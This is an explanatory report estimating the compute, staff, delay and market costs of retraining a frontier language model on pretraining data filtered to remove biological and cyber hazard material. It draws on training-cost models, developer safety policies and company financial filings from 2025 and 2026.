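# What it costs to retrain a frontier AI model from filtered data

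## What it means to retrain a model from filtered data

A large language model produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. What it has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little. Retraining the model from filtered data means discarding those weights, removing hazardous material from the training text, and training again from random weights. The developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) has reason to consider this when tests suggest that a finished or nearly finished model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems.

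Tests do not always show at once whether a model has a dangerous capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then still in development, had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy. The company tightened security around the model, paused internal work that did not meet the new controls, and continued testing. None of the steps in the notice involved the training data. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

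### Hazard thresholds

A hazard threshold is a capability level at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. The developer sets the threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the full wording of both thresholds. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1,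 the safety report published with the model, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies two capability levels, High and Critical, to each of three fields, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a Critical one could open new pathways. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a general instruction.

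Both companies set their lower threshold at wider access to known kinds of harm and their upper threshold at new kinds of harm. The difference matters for filtering because a filter can only remove what somebody has already written down.

No test shows exactly when a model becomes capable of giving significant help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. In 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would give such help to people with basic scientific training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites that statement alongside one from OpenAI, which treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agrees with Anthropic that its November 2026 model is below the CB-2 threshold, but complains that the company has not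 made clear what test result would have put the model above it. A developer considering retraining may therefore have to weigh a fairly predictable cost against a danger whose existence is still disputed.

### The stages of training, and where the knowledge comes in

Pretraining comes first and usually takes longest. The model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large corpus, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the errors. Many developers then add a shorter stage, called annealing or midtraining, in which they reset the learning rate, which controls the size of those adjustments, and train on a mix with more high-quality and specialized text. The resulting base model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a product through fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks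 and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.

A model acquires hazardous knowledge mostly in pretraining and annealing, when it trains on a wide range of text. A model that learns molecular biology from millions of documents also learns from the papers on making viruses more transmissible. Post-training can add skill in applying what the model knows, which is one reason to expect filtering to work better against biological hazards than against hacking.

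O'Brien and colleagues built their models for this purpose and published the details, which gives an unusually open view of the early stages. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and trained on 500 billion tokens of general text, followed by 50 billion tokens of annealing. Their filter begins with a list of technical terms. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms, which make up more than 90 percent of the corpus, pass without further checks. The filter either removes the rest immediately or sends them to a small classifier, a model that sorts documents into hazardous and harmless. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a classifier to score every document and removed those above a chosen threshold. Both teams then pretrained from scratch.

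Both teams trained their filtered models on as much text as their unfiltered baselines to keep the comparison fair. O'Brien and colleagues made slightly more than one pass through the remaining text, while Chen and colleagues drew replacement documents from a larger pool. A commercial developer would also have reason to keep the amount of text the same, since a model trained on less would probably be a weaker product. Restarting pretraining on a corpus that has lost 8 percent of its documents should therefore cost about as much as the original pretraining run.

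After retraining the base model, the developer has to repeat the later stages, because each one starts from the weights the previous stage produced. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning adjust one particular set of weights, and those adjustments do not fit a new base model with different weights. The developer also has to rerun the safety tests, because the earlier ones measured the old model.

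A developer that restarts training on filtered data keeps its code, its fine-tuning examples, its reinforcement-learning tasks and the settings it found by trial and error. It therefore has to repeat the final training run, which produces the released model, but not most of the experiments that led up to it. If it does not already have a filter, it also has to build and check one.

### What a developer can do after a crossing

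A restart on filtered data competes with several cheaper courses, and a developer can combine them.

A developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training. This keeps most of the pretraining, but it works only if the hazardous text came in late. Figures from O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it does not. Their stricter filter, which they set to remove too much rather than too little, took out 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of the annealing documents. Those shares are close, but pretraining used ten times as many tokens, so if the documents are of similar length, about nine tenths of the flagged material went in before annealing began. Developers also commonly shuffle their corpora, so a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining would have absorbed roughly half of the flagged pretraining text. Rewinding would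 help much only if the developer had held back its specialized biology text until the end of training.

Developers can instead keep the trained model and add safeguards. Unlearning changes the weights so that the model no longer shows the chosen knowledge. Refusal training teaches it to decline certain requests. Input and output classifiers leave the model unchanged and screen its prompts and responses. All of these cost far less than pretraining, but they may not last. Chen and colleagues give this doubt as their reason for filtering, saying that existing unlearning methods can struggle to remove harmful content fully without damaging other abilities.

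The developer can also withhold the model altogether or restrict it, as Anthropic does. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users, while organizations with beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. The previous version worked the same way, and Anthropic had judged that model to have CB-1 capabilities. So under Anthropic's policy, a model that crosses the lower threshold can still go on general sale. By Anthropic's own account, the classifiers also block some harmless requests. That drawback is still small compared with the cost of a second pretraining run, and a model kept wholly in-house would earn nothing from customers.

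Finally, a developer can filter the corpus for the next model instead of retraining the current one. This adds almost no compute, because the next run would take place anyway, but the current model usually still has to be restricted or repaired. A developer whose next pretraining run begins soon, say in two months, has little reason to redo the last one.

### Three costs

The compute cost of a restart is the price of the chips and electricity that the repeated stages use. Because a developer has limited chips, this cost includes the value of what they would otherwise have done, such as serving customers or training the successor.

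The delay from retraining is the time between when the original model could have shipped and when the retrained one can. It consists of the time spent on pretraining, post-training, testing and any work on the filter.

Market position covers the revenue, customers, and rank among competitors that the developer loses during that time. This loss depends on the length of the delay but isn't proportional to it. A company with a long lead might lose very little from a month's delay, while another might lose its lead.

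A decision by Anthropic in late 2026 helps to separate the three. The company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment first. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay set back the schedule and perhaps weakened the company's market position. It probably wasted little compute, since no finished run was discarded and the chips were free for other work in the meantime. It also required staff. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that more than 100 additional employees were moving to safety projects. A restart would set back the schedule, weaken a company's market position,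 waste compute and tie up staff, and would very likely take longer than six weeks.

Amodei is not a neutral judge of how much the delay hurt, because a damaging delay supports his argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. His remark about how far apart competitors are is easier to check and matters more here. If rivals are only a few months apart, a restart that takes a few months could erase the leader's whole advantage.

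### Units of compute

Estimates of compute cost rest on a few units, and the small models from *Deep Ignorance* can illustrate all of them.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, which for these models gives 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion, or about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP.

A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI training. O'Brien and colleagues ran their complete filtering process on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about 36 hours, or about 2,880 GPU-hours.

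Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves, and it is needed to convert between the other two units. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. One of the 6.9-billion-parameter models would need about 16,000 GPU-hours at an assumed utilization of 40 percent, or about 32,000 at 20 percent.

Filtering looks much smaller relative to training when measured in FLOP than in GPU-hours. The filter's classifier stage used an estimated 0.83 percent of the training FLOP, but filtering took 2,880 GPU-hours, about 18 percent of the 16,000 assumed for training. The two figures probably differ because the filtering job left its GPUs underused, partly because the keyword stage runs on CPUs. The gap would matter less at the frontier, where training takes more compute as models grow while filtering a given corpus takes the same amount.

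Converting GPU-hours into money requires choosing between rental cost and amortized cost. Rental cost is the price of hiring the chips. At an assumed $2 an hour, 16,000 GPU-hours cost $32,000. Amortized cost is the run's share of the purchase price of chips the developer owns. If a chip costs $30,000 and runs continuously for four years, each hour costs about 86 cents, and the same run costs about $14,000 before electricity, buildings and networking. These prices are round numbers for illustration. Amortized cost is the better guide to what a developer has spent on a run. For a restart, the rental price is often closer to what the company gives up, because a company short of chips must take them from other work or hire more.

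## The compute bill, from training-cost models

Developers of closed models rarely publish what a training run cost. Outsiders estimate it by working out how many hours of chip time the run used and multiplying by a price per hour. A restart repeats the final training run, so the same estimate gives a first figure for its compute cost.

The simplest way to find the chip time is to multiply the number of chips by the length of the run. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, did this for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The low figures give a total of about $130 million, and the high figures about $1.2 billion.

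The alternative is to estimate the FLOP and divide by the speed of the chips. That is easy when a developer discloses its model's parameters and training tokens, but most leading developers do not. For some closed models, Epoch AI infers the FLOP from benchmark scores, by comparison with models whose training compute is public. Its estimates for those public models were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For GPT-4.5, the two approaches differ by more than a factor of three. The middle of the cluster figures implies more than 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 35 percent utilization, while Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10²⁵, apparently inferred from benchmark scores.

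### Owning the chips, renting them, or counting everything

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, compared three ways of pricing a run. The one they prefer treats the developer as the owner of the hardware. It adds up the price of chips, servers and networking, then charges the run for the value that this equipment loses during training. They assumed that old hardware loses value at the rate at which new chips improve, which is 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or a little under 30 percent. The hardware part of the bill is then approximately

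value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Electricity comes on top and averaged 9 percent of the total.

By this method, GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million and Google's Gemini Ultra $30 million, in 2023 dollars. They were the most expensive runs that any developer had announced at the time, but the figures are now out of date. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4. For models trained on GPUs, the 90 percent range runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate, so GPT-4 could have cost anywhere from $12 million to $160 million. The hardware cost an estimated $800 million to buy, but a developer can reuse it when restarting training, so the purchase price matters mainly to a developer without a cluster.

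The rental method multiplies chip-hours by a cloud company's price, normally its rate for a three-year commitment. The results are on average about twice as high as the amortized figures. Both methods include electricity and networking, but rent also has to cover the building, the data-center staff, maintenance, interest on the money that bought the hardware, and the cloud company's profit, all of which the amortized figure omits. Some of these omissions are large. Servers account for only 60 percent of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), a summary for general readers by Cottier and his co-authors, says that rental prices overstate the cost of many frontier models because their developers often own the hardware.

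Two open models provide a check on the cost estimates by Cottier and colleagues. OPT-175B cost about $2 million, judging by Meta's log, compared with their estimates of $1.5 million at rental prices and $0.7 million amortized. BLOOM-176B, which is similar in size, cost about $1.2 million, judging by the project's budget, compared with estimates of $2 million at rental prices and $0.8 million amortized. The amortized estimate was too low in both cases. Two small runs are weak evidence about frontier models, but they are a reason not to assume that the amortized figure is enough when budgeting for a restart.

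The most inclusive method covers the whole development of a model. It multiplies the compute of the final run by 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2, to allow for experiments, failed attempts and evaluation. This raises the hardware cost of GPT-4 from $40 million to $90 million. The method also adds the pay and equity of the research staff, which made up 29 to 49 percent of the total across the four models examined this way.

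A restart costs much closer to the $40 million than to the $90 million because it repeats few of the experiments, though it does repeat some staff costs. At the paper's median compensation of $330,000 a year, 300 people working on a restart for six months would cost about $50 million, which is more than the chip bill for GPT-4. Staff would be a small part of the total for a run ten or twenty times as expensive, even at much higher pay.

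### A run the size of Grok 4

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula that turns FLOP into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The expression in brackets is the number of operations that one chip actually performs in an hour. They applied the formula to two Chinese developers, with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, utilization of 15 to 35 percent, and prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour. The peak speed is that of the H800, which has the same rated speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections. They therefore chose a low range of utilization, and a run on H100s should fall nearer the top of that range. The prices are assumptions, and every result would change in proportion to chip rents.

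Grok 4 is the natural test case because Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run in September 2026, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 35 percent utilization, each chip performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run takes about 400 million GPU-hours and costs about $0.8 billion at $2 per GPU-hour. Lee (2025) estimates in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data center could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month, so it could do roughly one Grok 4 run in that time.

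With 35 percent utilization and a price of $1.50, the cost falls to $0.6 billion. With 15 percent and $3, it rises to $2.8 billion. Both results are unlikely because each requires both inputs to be at the edge of their ranges. Denain and Wu treat the edges as the 10th and 90th percentiles of skewed (log-normal) distributions. If the two inputs vary independently, the median cost is about $1.3 billion, and 80 percent of outcomes lie between $0.75 billion and $2.25 billion.

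Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is lower than all of these. Epoch AI started from xAI's disclosures about Grok 3's hardware, assumed some scaling up, and estimated 246 million H100-hours and $490 million. To perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, the chips would have needed to run at 57 percent of the peak speed in the formula, well above the usual range. xAI may have used lower-precision arithmetic for part of the run, which raises the peak, or one of the two estimates may be wrong. Epoch AI warns that xAI's statements are often vague.

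The rental and amortized methods both give $490 million for this estimate, so the twofold gap between them has disappeared. The depreciation formula of Cottier and colleagues shows how that could happen. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 in 2025 at $26,000. Adding a share of the server and network, using Cottier and colleagues' markups, brings that to about $52,000. A chip worth that much at the start of a run loses about $1.93 in value for every hour of training, and electricity brings the total to roughly $2.10 an hour. Epoch AI assumed a rent of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. At 2025 prices, then, renting an H100 cost about as much as owning a new one, and uncertainty about utilization affects the bill far more than the choice of method.

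Some models that have raised safety concerns were smaller. One is Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic activated stronger protections in 2025. In its list of large models, Epoch AI estimates that training it took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, and labels the figure speculative. Under the same assumptions as before, 35 percent utilization and $2 per GPU-hour, repeating that run would have cost about $240 million.

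| Run | FLOP | GPU-hours at 35% utilization | Cost at 35% and $2 an hour | Full range of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (speculative) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 120 million | $0.24 billion | $0.18–0.84 billion |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 400 million | $0.8 billion | $0.6–2.8 billion |
| Extrapolation to late 2026, chips of 2025 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 4 billion | $8 billion | $6–28 billion |
| Same extrapolation, newer chips | 5 × 10²⁷ | fewer, on faster chips | $4.5 billion | $3.4–16 billion |

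### The share that goes to reinforcement learning

These calculations apply one utilization rate to the whole run, which was a fair simplification when nearly all the compute went into pretraining. Until recently, most language models used about a hundred times more compute in pretraining than in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, developers found ways to get much more out of reinforcement learning and quickly moved compute towards it. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

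Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently because the model has to write out long attempts at each task, one token after another, which uses far less of a chip's capacity than training on existing text. Denain and Wu account for this by assuming a lower utilization, but they give a range of 5 to 20 percent in the body of their article and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. The estimated cost depends heavily on which range is used.

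Suppose that reinforcement learning made up a tenth of Grok 4's operations. Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) would roughly fit that share if the two models had the same pretraining, though a difference between two rough estimates is weak evidence. Pretraining then takes about 360 million GPU-hours at 35 percent utilization. If reinforcement learning runs at 10 percent utilization, it adds 140 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, the total bill is $1.0 billion, compared with $0.8 billion if reinforcement learning also ran at 35 percent, and reinforcement learning accounts for more than a quarter of it. At 5 percent utilization, that share rises to 44 percent and the bill to $1.3 billion. At 1 percent, the bottom of the appendix range, reinforcement learning would make up 80 percent of a $3.5 billion bill, which is hard to believe when Epoch AI's estimate from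 hardware is $490 million.

A developer that restarts has to pay for both stages, because the reinforcement learning done on the old base model does not carry over to the new one. In this example, the developer would spend around $280 million repeating the reinforcement learning, which probably contributed little of the hazardous knowledge. That cost rises as the reinforcement learning stage grows. The developer could save some of this money by fine-tuning the new model on the old one's best answers, for instance in mathematics or programming, but would then have to make sure that those answers did not bring back what the filter had removed.

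Reinforcement learning could also make a restart cheaper. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the new techniques let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a model that needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could now be trained with $20 million and $2 million. A developer whose methods had improved since the original run might therefore train a smaller model on the filtered data and make up the lost performance in post-training. This would save little if the original model already made full use of those techniques.

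### The models of 2026

There appears to be no published estimate of training compute or cost for any closed model released in 2026. In early December, Epoch AI's table of training costs still ended with Grok 4, at about $500 million. Any figure for a current model therefore has to come from a trend or from limited information about hardware.

Compute for training frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. At that rate, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 would grow to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP around December 2026. This figure is an extrapolation, not an estimate for any particular model. For that much compute, with the same chips and prices, the formula gives 4 billion GPU-hours and a cost of $8 billion, with a range of $6 billion to $28 billion.

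No developer would do such a run entirely on H100-class chips, though. Epoch AI calculates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent range of 36 to 66 percent. Over 17 months, the central rate divides the cost by about 1.77, from $8 billion to $4.5 billion. The low and high ends of the range give $5.2 billion and $3.9 billion. Estimates based on specific chips are similar. Nvidia's GB200 has 1.76 times the performance per dollar of an H100, which gives a bill of $4.6 billion, and the newer GB300 has 2.33 times, which gives $3.4 billion.

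The adjustment is rougher than it looks. The data end in 2025, and most of the gain came in a single jump with Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The measure also compares purchase prices and peak speeds, so a developer gets the full saving only if its software uses the new chips as well as the old ones and rents follow purchase prices. A developer that still trains on H100s gets none of the saving. Google would pay considerably less than these amounts because it buys its own chips at close to manufacturing cost.

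The available facts about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra suggest a smaller run than the trend does. OpenAI said that Astra was its largest training run so far and used more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The GPUs were Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. OpenAI does not seem to have disclosed how long the run took. If it took 90 days, 100,000 GPUs would have supplied 216 million GPU-hours. Each chip has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so at 35 percent utilization the run would have used about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

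An H100 rents for $2 an hour. A chip with 2.5 times the speed and 1.76 times the performance per dollar costs about 1.4 times as much, so it would rent for about $2.80 an hour if rents scale with prices. At that rate, the 90 days cost about $0.6 billion, and each further 30 days would add $0.2 billion. On these assumptions, repeating Astra's final run would cost about as much as repeating Grok 4's, despite the year between them. Lower-precision arithmetic could double the FLOP without changing the cost, which depends only on hours and rent.

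A guess about one of Anthropic's models leads to a similar scale. The LessWrong post *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* supposes that Claude Mythos 5 uses 1.3 trillion parameters for each token. At six FLOP per parameter per token and an assumed 100 trillion tokens, its pretraining would have taken about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The agreement is weak evidence, since the parameter count is one person's guess and the token count is a round figure chosen for illustration.

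Leading models have fallen below the trend before. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that most of the best models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the largest runs grew fivefold a year. The trend follows the runs with the most compute, which do not always produce the best models. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken almost two years on 100,000 Blackwell chips, but would take about five and a half months on the 400,000 GPUs that, according to PC Gamer, are to come online for Astra's successors. The $4.5 billion figure is therefore a better guide to the cost of restarting one of those successors than of restarting a model that was on sale in 2026.

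### How fast the bill grows

Published estimates of how fast training costs are growing differ substantially. Cottier and colleagues found that the amortized cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 percent range of 2.0 to 2.9, and that the cost at rental prices had grown 2.5-fold a year. An Epoch AI page from November 2026 puts growth at 3.5-fold a year but does not explain how Epoch obtained the figure. Another Epoch AI page still gave 2.4-fold in December.

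The higher rate is consistent with the institute's other figures. If compute grows fivefold a year and a dollar buys 49 percent more performance each year, cost should grow about 3.4-fold. The lower rate comes from an older and broader sample of 41 models, which stops at the end of 2023 and includes systems for images and games as well as language. Including Google's chips also lowers it. Their prices are uncertain because Google did not sell them, and without them the paper's rate is about 2.9. Epoch AI's table lists GPT-4 at $40 million in March 2023 and Grok 4 at $500 million in July 2025, or about threefold growth a year, although two models are weak evidence of a trend. For language models since 2023, a rate near 3 or 3.5 fits better than 2.4.

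The choice of growth rate makes less difference over short periods. Projecting from Grok 4's $500 million gives a cost for the largest run at the beginning of 2027 of $1.8 billion at the lower rate and $3.2 billion at the higher one. Projecting from GPT-4, which dates from almost four years before 2027, gives $1.1 billion and $4.7 billion.

These rates describe each year's largest run, but a restart repeats a run of fixed size, which gets cheaper over time. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 percent a year, a developer that restarts one year later on new chips pays about two thirds of the original price. If the developer also keeps to the fivefold trend, retraining the older model at that point would take a fifth as much compute as training its successor.

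## The compute bill, from company accounts

Anyone estimating training costs from chips and FLOP has to guess what a developer pays for its compute. Company accounts record these payments, but they combine spending on every use of the chips. Calculating the cost of a training run from that total requires an estimate of the share of compute that went to final runs.

### Final runs as a share of research compute

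Denain and Wu estimated this share for three companies. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026. OpenAI made no such filing, so its total comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs in dollars |
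|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu converted each released model's training compute into dollars with the formula used above for Grok 4. The compute figures came mostly from Epoch AI's database and include pretraining and post-training. Developers pay for a model's compute some months before its release, so they matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later.

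Denain and Wu describe the error bars on all three shares as wide. For MiniMax without its Hailuo video models, they put the share at 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent range of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. The headline figure for MiniMax is even less certain, because Hailuo 02 alone could have cost from $5 million to $51 million.

The cost of the final runs also assumes a rent of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, while the research total for the Chinese companies is their actual spending. If MiniMax paid $1.50 an hour instead of the middle value of about $2.12, the final runs made up 16 percent of its research total. Z.ai's total leaves out the hardware it owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3 percent.

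Even with these errors, the three shares imply that companies spend four to ten times as much on research compute as on final runs. Cottier and colleagues used a median of 2.2 for the ratio of a model's whole development to its final run. The company totals probably give a higher ratio because they include basic research and unreleased models. They also include spending on wasted chip time, and experiments waste more of it than final runs do.

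OpenAI's share is probably the best guide for a leading American developer. Denain and Wu reason that a company behind the frontier can learn from others what works, spend less on experiments, and so have more of its budget left for final runs. MiniMax fits this idea but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to show whether it is right.

### Anthropic's spending in 2026

The most detailed accounts of a frontier developer come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with American regulators on 26 October ahead of a planned stock-market listing. The company has amended it several times since, and the accounts for 2026 are unaudited. They show that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion in the same period of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens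 the books*.

Anthropic does not disclose how much of this went to training. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. That is what remains after subtracting $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and at most $640 million for free access.

Applying OpenAI's share of 9.6 percent to that sum gives $0.57 billion for final runs in six months. MiniMax's share of 22.6 percent gives $1.34 billion. Both results depend on Anthropic dividing its compute roughly as those companies did. They would be too high if Anthropic's staff use Claude heavily. For example, if internal use took a quarter of the $5.93 billion, the range would fall to $0.4 to $1.0 billion.

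A restart would cost less than these totals, because they cover every model the company trained for release in the period. If half the money went to the largest run, repeating it would cost between $0.3 billion and $0.7 billion.

OpenAI's accounts allow only a much rougher calculation. Its audited statement for 2025 leaked to the writer Ed Zitron, and the *Financial Times* verified his reporting. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's total costs at $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. If all of that half, about $17 billion, had paid for research compute, the same shares would put a year's final runs at $1.6 billion to $3.8 billion. This estimate is too high in one respect, because some of the money certainly paid for serving ChatGPT's users, but it also omits compute that OpenAI bought from other suppliers.

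### Why the trend gives a higher figure

The extrapolation from Grok 4 put the largest run of late 2026 at about $4.5 billion on newer chips. A run at that price would have taken 76 percent of the $5.93 billion, a far larger share than at any of the three companies. Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 totaled only $7.3 billion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

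Part of the gap arises because the two figures are for different dates. If models come out about a quarter after the money for them is spent, Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026 paid for models released around July. If the cost of the largest run grows about 3.4-fold a year and reaches $4.5 billion in December, it would be about $2.6 billion in July, which is still 44 percent of the $5.93 billion.

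The rest probably has several causes. The trend follows the largest run by any company, and Anthropic may not have made one that large. Anthropic also trains on a mix of Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD chips under long contracts, and it may pay less for the same computation than the rents in the cost models. There could also be an error in the other direction, because the shares come from 2024 and 2025, when developers had only begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, and final runs may now take more of the research budget.

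Later spending narrows the gap. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* puts compute and infrastructure costs at $18.81 billion for the first nine months of the year. Subtracting the first half leaves $9.86 billion for the third quarter. If two thirds of that again went to training, research and internal use, final runs cost between $0.6 billion and $1.5 billion in three months, as much as in the previous six. But some of the increase reflects higher prices. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion of the quarter's total on short-term compute contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones, according to the amended prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

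Company accounts suggest that restarting training for a model already on sale in 2026 would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps a little over a billion. That agrees with the estimate of about $0.6 billion for repeating Astra's final run, which was based on a number of chips and an assumed 90 days. The two calculations share few assumptions, so their agreement gives both some support, although they concern different companies.

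### What a restart reuses and what it repeats

Most of a research budget pays for work that remains useful if the developer restarts training. Denain and Wu list experiments at various scales, synthetic data (text that models write for use in training), tests of ideas before a final run, and models that the company never releases. They point out that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. A developer repeating its own run is in a better position than any competitor, because it also has the code and records from the first attempt.

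Most of the data work carries over as well. The developer has already collected the text, removed duplicates and scored documents for quality, and now has to filter the result. The synthetic data needs filtering too, since a model that learned hazardous material may have reproduced some of it. Before the full run, a careful developer would also train a few small models on the filtered corpus to check that filtering removes the intended knowledge from a model without doing much damage to its other abilities. These runs cost little compared with the final one.

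A restart repeats every stage of training but does not guarantee an equally good model. The new base model starts from different random weights and is trained on somewhat different text, so it will be better than the old one at some things and worse at others. It might have regressions, such as formatting tables badly or stopping too early on long programming tasks. Staff have to find these faults, work out whether they come from the base model or from post-training, and fix them without causing new ones. They had already done this for the old model, but some of those fixes may have worked only because of that model's particular behavior.

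The original run's FLOP count includes none of this work. Some of it needs chips, because a serious regression can require another round of reinforcement learning. If repairs added 20 percent to the compute, a $0.6 billion restart would cost $0.72 billion. The rest is staff time. In the earlier example, 300 people working for six months cost about $50 million. Even at three times the pay, they would cost $150 million, a quarter of the $0.6 billion chip bill.

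Salaries probably understate what the developer loses, though. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, so 300 people would be less than 6 percent of its staff. But few people can diagnose a faulty frontier model, and those who can would otherwise be working on the next one. A developer can rent more chips within months if it pays enough, but people who know its training system are harder to hire.

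Customers also notice faults that benchmarks miss. Thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to how well its models worked in practice compared with competitors', and says that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. This is a blogger's judgment, and it doesn't show that a new base model caused the problem. But it suggests that a developer would be unwise to ship a retrained model as soon as its benchmark scores matched the old ones.

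This time, the engineers can run the old and new models on the same requests and look for differences, which should make regressions quicker to find. Some differences will be intended, since the restart was meant to make the new model worse at certain things.

### What the chips would otherwise have done

The figures so far value chip time at what a developer pays for it. For a company that is short of chips, a better measure is opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of those chips. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more customer demand than it can serve, according to Tom's Hardware. It runs all its compute as one pool, so a restart takes chips away from serving customers or from other research.

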